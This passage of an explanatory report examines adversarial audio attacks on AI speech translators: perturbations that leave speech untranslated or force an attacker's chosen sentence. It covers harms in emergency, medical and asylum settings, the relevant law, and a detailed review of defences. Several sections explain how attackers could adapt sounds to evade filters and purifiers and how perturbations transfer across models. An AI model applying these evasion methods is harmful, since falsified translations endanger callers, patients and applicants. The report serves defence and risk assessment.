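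A competing service, announced in Convey911's *ConveyConnect Launches AI Interpreter Built for 911 and Emergency Communications* (2026), covers 26 languages and lets the call-taker switch to a human interpreter with one touch. The company recommends AI for predictable, structured calls and human interpreters for high-stakes ones. This is sensible, but the call-taker has to decide which kind of call it is, and at the start may have only the machine's translation to judge by. If the system translates "chest pain" as "back pain", the call may seem routine. Neither company gives an error rate in its announcement.

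Police1's *How this AI assistant can create situational clarity* describes a 1995 911 call from a young girl in Lowell, Massachusetts, who was not a native English speaker and was whispering because a gunman was still in her home. The call-taker never made out the word "shooting", which delayed medical aid and could have led officers into gunfire, since they thought they were going to help an injured child. They found the girl wounded and her three siblings dead. It is unclear whether faster help would have saved anyone. The mishearing was human and involved no translation software or attack. The article is sponsored by a company that sells AI to 911 centres, and its suggestion that AI could have changed the outcome is untested.

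#### One call, two failures

The following call and its times are hypothetical, except for the wait for an interpreter, which is based on 911Translate's estimate. A French tourist in Atlanta dials 911 and says "Mon père a mal à la poitrine" ("My father has chest pain"). The 911 centre can see the caller's location.

Suppose first that the translator repeats the French sentence. The call-taker knows within seconds that something is wrong. She asks the caller to say it again, gets French again, and after 30 seconds requests a human interpreter, who joins 2.5 to 10.5 minutes into the call. Until then she can send an ambulance to the address, but she can't tell the crew what to expect or tell the son what to do if his father collapses.

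Now suppose the translator outputs "My father has back pain". The call-taker has no reason to doubt it. She asks whether he has fallen, the translator translates the question correctly, and the son says no, which fits back pain. She gives the call a low priority, and the ambulance arrives after 40 minutes instead of ten.

| | Source language repeated | False symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices | The call-taker, within seconds | Possibly nobody until the crew arrives |
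| Delay | 2.5 to 10.5 minutes before the two can talk | 30 minutes before the ambulance arrives |
| How they recover | A human interpreter joins | The son describes the symptom again, or the crew examines the father |

The false symptom is worse here, mainly because call-takers who hear it have no reason to look for help. But the harm depends on the centre's procedures. If call-takers send an ambulance only once they know the problem, the untranslated sentence could delay help by ten minutes in an emergency. If they treat every call in a foreign language as urgent until an interpreter confirms otherwise, the false symptom does little damage.

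An open question could also have exposed the mistake. If the call-taker had asked "Where exactly does it hurt?", the son would have said "la poitrine" again, and a translator that had failed only once would probably have got it right. So an attacker would have to control several answers in a row. Liu and colleagues did not try to falsify a symptom or deceive anyone over several turns. An ordinary translation error is a much more likely cause of the second call than an attack.

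### Police, courts and asylum interviews

None of the error rates above comes from a police encounter, a courtroom or an asylum interview, so the consequences in these settings are largely inferred. Companies do market automatic translation to the police. Motorola Solutions (2026), which makes radios and other equipment for emergency services, announced AI features that translate for first responders in real time. The announcement is not evidence of how many officers use these features or how accurate they are at a noisy roadside.

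An officer would probably notice if a device repeated an order in English instead of translating it. If the output appeared only on the other person's phone, the officer might mistake that person's silence for a refusal. A mistranslation could do more harm, because someone who answers "yes" to a mistranslated question may appear to have agreed to a search or admitted an offence, and the two may leave with different ideas of what happened. An officer can often phone an interpreter, but rarely during a confrontation.

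Courts and asylum offices have more time, so they can book an interpreter in advance and adjourn if a translator fails obviously. The delay is a burden, especially for someone in detention, but the error goes no further. A false sentence that nobody notices becomes part of the record. Decision-makers may rely on it months later, and they may conclude that an applicant is lying if the account contains two different dates for the same event. The applicant often cannot read the record to correct it. Reversing a condition, as Google Translate did with the headache instruction, could change the meaning of testimony just as easily.

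In a survey by the market research firm CSA Research, cited in slides by the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, only 1 per cent of respondents thought automated interpreting was already as accurate as qualified human interpreters in complex conversations, and 8 per cent expected it to be soon. More respondents, 49 per cent, accepted machines for routine, repetitive conversations, where the stakes seemed lower. Only 44 per cent agreed that a machine was better than no interpreter at all. These are opinions rather than measurements, but the last figure suggests that many respondents considered a bad interpretation worse than none. They may well be right about hearings, which can wait for an interpreter.

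### Who bears most of the risk

People without a common language are the most at risk, because they cannot talk to each other without the device. If the French speaker and the doctor both know some Spanish, they can get through the conversation in Spanish, or at least use a few words of it to check the translation. *Evaluating LingualAI* reports that about 25 million people in the United States, or 8 per cent of those aged five or over, speak English less than "very well".

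Patients who speak some English can catch only some translation errors. In a letter on language access, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) warned providers not to assume that someone who speaks some English can follow medical vocabulary. Such a patient might notice if "foot" replaced "chest", but not if one drug name replaced another. The patient is also in a weaker position than the doctor, who can end the conversation and call an interpreter. Youdelman and de Kervor point out that many patients do not know they have a right to one.

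Speakers of poorly supported languages face more errors and have fewer alternatives to an app. In the test by Feinberg and colleagues, the app made a clinically significant error in 14.3 per cent of the passages in Spanish and Vietnamese, but in 42.9 per cent of those in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. Health services also have particular trouble finding interpreters for the languages of smaller immigrant and refugee groups, so speakers of these languages are more likely to depend on an app.

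It is unclear whether speakers of poorly supported languages are also more vulnerable to attacks. The language-confusion attack on Whisper did the most damage to languages with little training data, but the untranslation attack seems to work best on speech that the model transcribes well, which would make speakers of major languages easier targets. Poor support does make an attack harder to recognise. If a hospital's translator often fails in Amharic, neither the patient nor the hospital will find another failure unusual.

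An attacker might also target one group by adapting the selective sounds described earlier, which researchers have tested only on transcription. A clinic's device could then fail for speakers of one language while the staff saw it working normally with everyone else. The failures that group reported would look like the usual problems with a less common language.

### What the law requires

The most specific US rule concerns healthcare. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which according to Youdelman and de Kervor includes almost the entire health system. Under this section, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires providers to take reasonable steps to give patients with limited English meaningful access, and to make language assistance free, accurate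 and timely. When a patient needs interpretation, the provider must offer a qualified interpreter, though the patient may decline.

A separate clause requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access, if accuracy is essential, or if the source material contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Most conversations between doctors and patients would meet at least one of these conditions.

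Whether this clause covers speech is debatable. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* describe machine translation as "text-based", "sometimes with an option for audio input or output". A cascaded system fits that description well because its translation stage works on text, but an end-to-end system fits it less well. A literal reading could therefore make a hospital's duties depend on its translator's architecture, which companies often don't disclose. Youdelman and de Kervor read the clause as covering both speech-based and text-based translation. Their reading serves the rule's purpose better but goes beyond the wording.

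In practice, the duty to offer an interpreter probably matters more. A translator can check a leaflet before a patient reads it, but anyone who checks each sentence of a live conversation before the patient hears it is doing an interpreter's job. A qualified interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages and must follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. This definition plainly describes a person, so a hospital that offers only an app would struggle to argue that it has complied.

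Under the rule's emergency exception, if there is an imminent threat to someone's safety and no qualified interpreter is immediately available, staff may rely on an unqualified adult, or even a child, while they find one. Once there, the interpreter must confirm or supplement what was said. The exception does not mention software. An emergency department that used an app for those first minutes would have to argue that this was a reasonable step. Having an interpreter review the conversation afterwards would strengthen that argument and give the hospital a chance to catch a false sentence.

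These language provisions were still in force in July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the Section 1557 rule in October 2025, but only those on gender identity. In June 2026, HHS confirmed that it would keep enforcing the protections against national origin discrimination, which include the language requirements.

Protection outside healthcare has become weaker. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers any programme with federal funding, which can include police departments, courts and 911 centres. Federal agencies used to apply it to policies with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one (known as disparate impact). The Justice Department dropped this from its rules on 10 December 2025, as the Department of Transportation (2026) noted when it did the same in June. HHS followed in July, arguing that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. According to LeadingAge,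 which represents providers of services for older people, the July change applies only to Title VI, so it should leave the Section 1557 rule intact.

Suppose a 911 centre buys an automatic translator that works well in Spanish and badly in Burmese. Burmese speakers get worse help, even though nobody intends to discriminate. Under the old rules, a federal agency could have investigated the unequal effect itself. Now it would have to find evidence of intent, although HHS still accepts statistical disparities as part of that evidence. Individuals lose less from the change, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that they could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* criticises the Justice Department for giving up a tool that protected people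 with limited English.

The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its 2011 guidance on how Title VI applies to people with limited English. AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) gives 14 July 2026 as the effective date. The guidance was written for organisations the department funds, not for its own asylum officers. Title VI itself remains in force, but a local agency deciding whether a translation app is good enough now has less official advice to go on.

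The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly by how it is used. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating and classifying emergency calls and helping officials examine asylum applications, but it does not name speech translation. A device that only translates a caller's words may therefore fall outside the list, while a system that also ranks calls by urgency would probably be covered. For asylum cases, the Act's preamble mentions translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may not count as high-risk. Interpreting the interview is harder to call preparatory, since the translated answers are often the main evidence for the decision.

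## Which defences work and what they cost

The law can require a hospital to offer an interpreter, but that does not make a machine translator harder to attack. Wu et al. and Liu et al. each tested a few defences against their own attacks. Audio processing that needs little computation stopped some of the attacks. The one method that stopped most untranslation attacks took far longer to run than the translation. Most other candidate defences come from related fields such as speaker verification and text translation, so estimates of how well they would protect a speech translator are partly guesswork.

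### At the microphone

The cheapest defence is to move the microphone closer to the speaker. Moving it from 50 to 10 centimetres away makes the voice about 14 decibels louder in the recording, while noise from a phone across the table gets only slightly louder. In the playback test by Wu and colleagues, the untranslation sound rarely worked unless it was louder than the speech. A headset would probably have stopped most of these attacks, although the team did not test one. A button that ends the recording as soon as the speaker releases it would also keep out a sound played afterwards. Neither measure helps if the attacker has altered a video or intercepted a file.

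### Filtering, compression and rounding

A perturbation depends on fine details of the waveform, so processing that blurs these details may break the attack while leaving the speech intelligible. Wu and colleagues tested this on altered recordings from their earlier experiments. A low-pass filter removes everything above a chosen frequency, and a band-pass filter keeps only a middle range. Quantisation rounds every sample to a coarser scale. MP3 compression discards details that listeners would hardly notice. The table shows some of their results.

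| Processing | Sample-level attacks still working (%) | Universal attacks still working (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter, 4 kHz | 79.49 | 95.12 |
| Low-pass filter, 1 kHz | 68.21 | 88.69 |
| Band-pass filter, 0.25–4 kHz | 71.28 | 80.96 |
| Band-pass filter, 0.25–1 kHz | 46.15 | 53.98 |
| Quantisation, setting 256 | 83.59 | 89.97 |
| Quantisation, setting 512 | 59.49 | 66.84 |
| MP3 compression | 48.31 | 78.41 |

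Even the best of these defences left nearly half the sample-level attacks working, and universal attacks survived each defence better. One likely reason is that universal sounds had a much larger budget. A universal sound also has to work with many different sentences, so it probably depends less on exact values.

The two filters that remove everything above 1 kHz would be hard to use, because much of what distinguishes consonants lies above that frequency. Wu and colleagues do not report how well the model translated after any of this processing, so when an attack failed, the model may have produced either a good translation or a garbled one.

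The quantisation results seem inconsistent with Wu and colleagues' description of 256 and 512 as numbers of levels. More levels mean finer rounding, which should have left more attacks working at 512, but fewer worked. The results make sense if the settings are the sizes of the rounding steps on a 16-bit scale. Either way, the 256 setting amounts to 8-bit sound.

Liu and colleagues got a very different result with 8-bit quantisation, which cut successful chosen-meaning attacks from 52 to 12 out of 60.

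| Processing | Perturbation, successes out of 60 | Music, successes out of 10 | Similarity to the original translation (perturbation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Added noise | 45 | 7 | 0.05 |
| Low-pass filter, 6 kHz | 35 | 8 | 0.09 |
| MP3 compression | 27 | 8 | 0.09 |
| Resampling to 12 kHz | 21 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Quantisation, 8-bit | 12 | 4 | 0.14 |

Attacks that force a particular sentence are apparently easier to disrupt than attacks that keep the output in French. In this test, noise 64 decibels weaker than the signal, with about 1/1,600 of its amplitude, broke seven of the 52 successful attacks, so some of them must have worked only by a narrow margin.

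The last column matters more to a listener. Quantisation mostly removed the attacker's sentence, but the average similarity to the correct translation rose only from 0.03 to 0.14, where 1 would mean the same sentence. Average similarity to the attacker's sentence was also low, at 0.27. Someone who had been told "You did very well" would usually have received some other sentence instead of the praise or the attacker's insult. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing does not fully restore the original meaning and may itself damage it. They do not report what 8-bit quantisation does to unaltered speech, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the defence.

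The same processing may work differently against other attacks. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) finds that a low-pass filter could be effective against a sound that suppresses part of Whisper's output. A service that chose a low-pass filter because of this finding would get little protection from untranslation.

Processing can also reveal an attack without undoing it. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) describes WaveGuard, which transcribes a recording before and after processing it. The two transcripts match for ordinary speech but differ markedly if the recording has been altered. This could work well against a chosen-meaning attack, given how much quantisation changed the output. It would miss the untranslation attack, which leaves the transcript intact. The service would have to compare translations instead, and those would still match if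 the French sentence survived the processing, as it often did.

### Drowning the perturbation in noise

Diffusion purification goes further than a filter. It first adds random noise to the recording:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n,

where x is the recording, n is random noise and a is a number slightly below 1. With a = 0.99, the recording keeps 99.5 per cent of its amplitude and receives noise with a typical amplitude of 0.1. The noise covers the attacker's small changes. A diffusion model that has learned what clean speech sounds like then removes the noise step by step, ideally without bringing the perturbation back.

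Wu and colleagues used a published purifier, WavePurifier, with its default settings. Only 15.46 per cent of the sample-level attacks and 29.56 per cent of the universal ones still worked, by far their best result. But the purifier took an average of 39.3 seconds to process a 7.5-second clip, while the translation took 1.035 seconds. A live translator using it would fall further behind with every sentence. The delay would matter less on a video platform, where viewers do not need subtitles within seconds of the upload.

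Purification can be faster than this, and the delay depends largely on how many diffusion steps the purifier uses. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced a purifier called AudioPure. Processing a clip of about one second took 0.10 seconds without purification, 0.55 seconds with one diffusion step and 2.68 seconds with ten.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, asked whether AudioPure needs its slow step, which removes the noise it first adds to the audio. They tested systems that check whether a voice belongs to a particular person, and measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. An attack raised this rate from 1.25 to 69.35 per cent. AudioPure lowered it to 3.85 per cent, and adding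 AudioPure's noise without removing it lowered it to 4.05 per cent, so the noise evidently accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

Bai and colleagues therefore trained a small network to select helpful noise for each recording and left out the removal step. Their purifier and the speaker check together took 0.014 seconds per second of audio, or about a tenth of a second for a 7.5-second clip. In the same comparison, AudioPure took 0.050 seconds per second of audio, and a variant that adapts the amount of noise to each recording took 1.085.

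Speed would no longer be the obstacle, but the result may not carry over to translation. Two of the three gradient-based attacks apparently limit the change to each sample to less than 0.001, on a scale where the maximum is 1. The purifier's noise, with a typical amplitude of up to about 0.01, could easily mask such changes. Liu and colleagues' default budget is 0.1, ten times as large as that noise. Noise strong enough to mask their perturbation might also make the words unintelligible, which would be a bigger problem for translation than for a speaker check, since the latter largely doesn't depend on the words.

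*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that a purifier tuned to recover words can also remove the subtle traces that identify synthetic speech. A call centre that checks for synthetic voices should therefore do so before it purifies the audio.

### Training the model to withstand errors

Developers can also change the model through adversarial training. They add manipulated examples to the training data together with the correct outputs, so the model learns to produce those outputs despite the manipulation. Wu and colleagues needed about a minute to run the untranslation attack on one recording, so making 50,000 examples would take a single graphics card about five weeks. Using a shorter, weaker version of the attack would save time, but the model might learn less from it.

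*Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of robust training for speech translation that takes fewer resources. It addresses wrong word endings of the kind non-native speakers produce, such as "you bring us happy" instead of "happiness". Its "adversarial" examples are spoken sentences with such errors, which a program selects because they disrupt the translation. They contain no computed noise.

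Issam and colleagues teach a model to handle faulty sentences without synthesising thousands of them as speech. They first train it to give a spoken word and its written form similar internal representations. They then take a correct recording and, for example, replace the representation of the spoken "happiness" with that of the written "happy". The model learns to translate the sentence correctly despite the error.

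CMRT improved translations of faulty speech by an average of 3.4 BLEU points over an ordinary model across four language pairs. Training on synthesised faulty speech gained another 1.4 points, but reduced quality on the ordinary test recordings by 3.6 points. On those recordings, CMRT lost 0.6 points compared with the model it started from, or about 0.9 compared with the ordinary model. CMRT's extra training took less than two hours, after almost 16 hours for the first stage.

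CMRT would be useful to many people who speak a second language through a translator. There is no reason to expect it to stop an attack, because training a model to tolerate wrong word endings does not prepare it for a second of computed noise. The experiment still gives an idea of the trade-off that training against attacks would probably involve. Even that training might protect only against the kind of manipulation it covered. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports attacks on speech recognition that alter features of the speech and regenerate the sound from them. These attacks still worked against models with adversarial training and input processing.

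A third defence repairs the model's internal signals while it runs. *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a method called SPIRIT. It finds the neurons that react most strongly to adversarial noise and replaces their values with estimates from a denoised copy of the recording. It requires no retraining. SPIRIT blocked nearly 99 per cent of attacks that used sound to draw harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio, with no loss of quality in ordinary conversations, but responses took about three times as long.

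The 99 per cent figure is less impressive for a translator. The test counted a defence as successful if the reply did not begin with a phrase such as "Sure", so some nonsensical replies passed. Nonsense is a harmless answer to a request for bomb-making instructions, but a translator that produces it has failed.

### Restricting the decoder's choice of words

Restricting the decoder's output would be a more direct remedy for untranslation. If the listener has asked for English, the software could set the probability of every French token to zero, but Wu and colleagues consider this impractical.

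Tokens are often fragments of words, and many fragments belong to several languages. English and French both use tokens such as "table" and "port", so a ban on French tokens would either miss them or damage English output. Translations also legitimately contain foreign words, and a strict ban would remove tokens needed for an English sentence about "Crédit Agricole" or "crème brûlée".

*Language Confusion Gate* shows how to make such a ban more flexible. Before each token, a small network uses the model's internal state to select which kinds of token to allow, so a foreign name can pass when it fits. But the gate sorts tokens mainly by script and puts everything in the Latin alphabet in one group, so it could keep Chinese characters out of an English translation but cannot distinguish French from English or German. An attacker's sound also affects the internal state that the gate relies on,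 so one perturbation might cause errors in both the model and the gate.

Language-contrastive decoding penalises suspicious words instead of banning them. At each step, the software runs the decoder once with the correct language token and again with a token for a language it wants to avoid. The score of a candidate word w is essentially

P(w | English token) − λ · P(w | French token),

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. A name such as "Lyon" is probable with both tokens, so it loses some of its score but can still win if no English alternative fits.

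Suppose an attack has raised the probability of "Vous" to 0.60 with the English token, while "You" has 0.35. With the French token, "Vous" has 0.90 and "You" has 0.01. If λ is 0.5, "Vous" scores 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 and "You" scores about 0.35, so the decoder writes "You" and the attack fails at the first word. If λ is only 0.1, "Vous" scores 0.51 and "You" still scores about 0.35, so the decoder writes "Vous".

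*Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* used a λ of 0.1 against ordinary errors by text translators. Combined with a related penalty on invented content, this reduced outputs in the source language from 55 to 28 among 57,684 translations by one model, and unwanted English outputs from 260 to 88. Between English and German or French, quality fell slightly, from 61.3 to 60.7 on chrF2, a score based on matching character sequences. Most of that loss came from the penalty on invented content. The method needs no retraining, but it has to run the decoder again for each additional language token, and the software has to know which language the speaker is using.

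The untranslation attack pushes the probabilities with the English token towards those with the French one. If the two became equal, contrastive decoding would fail, because the penalty would shrink every score by the same factor and leave "Vous" in first place for any λ below 1. In practice, the attack stops much earlier, as soon as the output is French. Contrastive decoding could therefore force the attacker to continue for longer or use a larger perturbation, so it is worth testing on a speech translator.

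Developers can also train the model to prefer the right language. *TLPO* (2026) describes training that targets the first token where a text model switches to the wrong language and makes better alternatives more probable there. Because the untranslation attack depends heavily on the first few tokens, such training might make it harder. So far, the evidence comes from text models that made mistakes without being attacked.

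### Checking the language of the output

Wu and colleagues' program uses a language classifier to check whether an attack has worked. The translation service could run the same kind of classifier and raise an alarm when the output is not in the language the listener chose. The team's own classifier would have flagged every sample-level attack they counted as a success, because they used it to decide which attacks succeeded. They had no reason to measure how often it would raise a false alarm about a correct translation, so that rate is unknown.

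The following invented cases, all from French into English, show where such a check would run into trouble.

| The speaker's words | The translator's output | Probable result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "Vous avez très bien fait" | "Vous avez très bien fait" | Justified alarm |
| "Possible" | "Possible" | Unreliable, because the word exists in both languages |
| "Marie Dupont, Lyon" | "Marie Dupont, Lyon" | Possible false alarm about a correct output |
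| "Elle habite à Aix-en-Provence" | "She lives in Aix-en-Provence" | Possible false alarm because of the long French name |
| "Vous avez très bien fait" | "Are you insane?" | No alarm |

Short replies and names are common in conversations, especially when a doctor or call-taker asks for personal details. The software could ignore outputs of fewer than four words, judge several short turns together, and remove names before classifying the text. Related languages remain hard to tell apart at any length. According to the study of contrastive decoding, its count of Croatian sentences left untranslated when the target was Serbian may be too high, because language identification is unreliable for such a close pair.

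Mixed-language speech is harder to check because a correct translation may contain more than one language. If a French speaker quotes an English slogan, for example, the correct German translation may keep the slogan in English. A classifier that assigns one label to a whole passage could correctly ignore the slogan, but it could also miss a sentence that an attack had left in French. Checking each sentence separately would catch more failures but probably produce more false alarms.

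False alarms matter less if the first response is mild. A check that wrongly flags one sentence in a hundred would raise about two false alarms in a 200-sentence conversation. That would be a nuisance if each alarm brought in an interpreter, but users would hardly notice if the software just translated the sentence again, perhaps after compressing the audio to MP3 or with a stronger penalty on French words. Only repeated alarms would then need a person's attention. Attacks are probably very rare, so most correct alarms would come from ordinary malfunctions, which also need fixing.

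Even when the listener has noticed the failure, the check can inform the speaker, and the software can react before anyone complains.

The delay added by the check depends on the kind of translation. A translator that waits for the end of each sentence can check the text before displaying or speaking it, and the delay should be negligible. In simultaneous translation, the classifier has to work from an unfinished sentence. If it needs five words and the speaker takes 0.4 seconds for each, the check adds as much as two seconds to the translator's usual lag. Only captions could avoid this delay, because the translator could display the words at once and withdraw them later if necessary.

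A language check can't detect a wrong translation in the correct language, such as "Are you insane?" or a sentence that gives the wrong dose. To evade the check, an attacker would have to leave most of the output in English, which largely defeats the purpose of an untranslation attack. A determined attacker would therefore be more likely to change the meaning instead, which is harder to do but also harder for the victims to notice.

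### A second opinion

Catching a false sentence requires comparing the meaning of the output with what the speaker said. A service could do this by giving the same recording to a second translator. If one model outputs "You did very well" and the other "Are you insane?", the software should withhold both and ask the speaker to repeat the sentence.

The comparison is useful only if the attack does not mislead both models. The perturbations by Xie and colleagues hardly affected Whisper, which has a different design from the two models they were computed for, but the researchers leave open whether an attacker could compute one that works on all three. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, most of the attacks compared carried over poorly from Whisper to models of another design, but the paper's own attack did considerably better, even against defended models. A second model from a different developer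 or with a different design is still the safer choice, because a fine-tuned copy of the first would probably share its weaknesses.

Running a second translator roughly doubles the computation, and the two will often word the same sentence differently. The software would need to measure how similar the translations are in meaning and flag any pair that scores below a threshold. A low threshold would miss a change from "Tuesday" to "Thursday", because the two sentences would still score as very similar. A high threshold would interrupt the conversation whenever one model chose an unusual phrase. Comparing numbers, dates and negations separately would help catch the errors that matter most.

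Back-translation lets the speaker check the English output by translating it back into French and displaying the result. After a chosen-meaning attack, the speaker would see "Êtes-vous fou ?" and know at once that something was wrong. The software translates back from text, so the attacker's sound cannot affect that step.

Back-translation can mislead the speaker when an attack leaves the speech untranslated. If the output is still "Vous avez très bien fait", a translator asked to produce French will probably return the sentence unchanged, and the speaker will see exactly what they said. The software therefore also needs to check the output's language. The speaker should still judge the back-translation, rather than the software automatically comparing it with its own transcript. Liu and colleagues' perturbation can produce the attacker's chosen meaning in several languages at once, so the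 transcript might also be false and match the false translation.

The main drawback of back-translation is the time it takes the speaker. Reading back every sentence before the listener receives it would slow a conversation considerably, and someone who cannot read or look at a screen could not do it. It is more realistic to confirm only the few statements that matter most, such as an allergy, an address or consent.

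A human interpreter remains the most dependable fallback, because audio optimised to fool a model has no special effect on a person who hears the speaker directly. Good reasons to call one include repeated language alarms, disagreement between two translators, or a speaker rejecting the back-translation. A fluent but false translation may trigger none of these warnings, so an interpreter should be present from the start for a diagnosis or a court hearing.

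After the handover, the interpreter should also go over the important facts from before the alarm, as US health rules already require after an unqualified person has helped in an emergency. If every alarm led straight to an interpreter, however, an attacker could use easily produced noise to tie up the few interpreters available. Trying an automatic repair first would make this attack harder.

### Attackers who know the defence

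A defence that stops existing adversarial recordings may fail against an attacker who accounts for it when making new ones. For MP3 compression, the attacker's program would compress each altered recording before giving it to the model, and keep only the changes that still worked. Rounding has no useful gradient, but attackers can usually get around this by ignoring the rounding step when they compute the gradient.

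Wu and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to signal processing in this way, but did not test it. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they included noise and echoes in the calculation to prepare their music for playback in a room. An attacker could probably use the same method to prepare a sound for a filter.

| Defence | Tested on attacks against speech translation | Tested on an attacker who knew the defence |
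|---|---|---|
| Filtering, compression, quantisation | Yes, by Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues | No |
| Diffusion purification | Yes, by Wu and colleagues | Not on translation |
| Learned noise | No, only on speaker verification | Yes, by Bai and colleagues |
| CMRT | Only on faulty word endings | No |
| Language-contrastive decoding | No, only on ordinary errors in text translation | No |
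| Language check on the output | No | No |
| Second model | No, only indirectly through speech recognition | No |
| Back-translation | No | No |

Bai and colleagues gave the attacker full access to both the purifier and the speaker verification model, and report that their method remained competitive with other purifiers. This is the most demanding test in the table, though it covers speaker verification rather than translation. Issam and colleagues used one fixed set of faulty sentences for all their models, so they did not search for new weaknesses in the model after its robust training.

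Combining several modest defences may still be worthwhile. An attacker would then need a single sound that defeats, for example, a filter, a contrastive decoder and a language check, and that sound would probably have to be louder or longer. It is unclear how much louder, and each added defence brings its own delay and false alarms.

### What the developers were told

Wu and colleagues shared their findings with Meta to help it strengthen the Seamless models, but they do not report whether Meta replied, confirmed the problem or changed anything. Other developers can use the evaluation material they published to test their own defences, but it also makes attacks somewhat easier.

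Even a quick fix from Meta would not protect copies of the Seamless models that people have already downloaded. These copies stay vulnerable until the people who run them install the new version or put a defence in front of the old one, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all customers at once. An attacker can also keep a copy of the old model and continue to prepare sounds on it.
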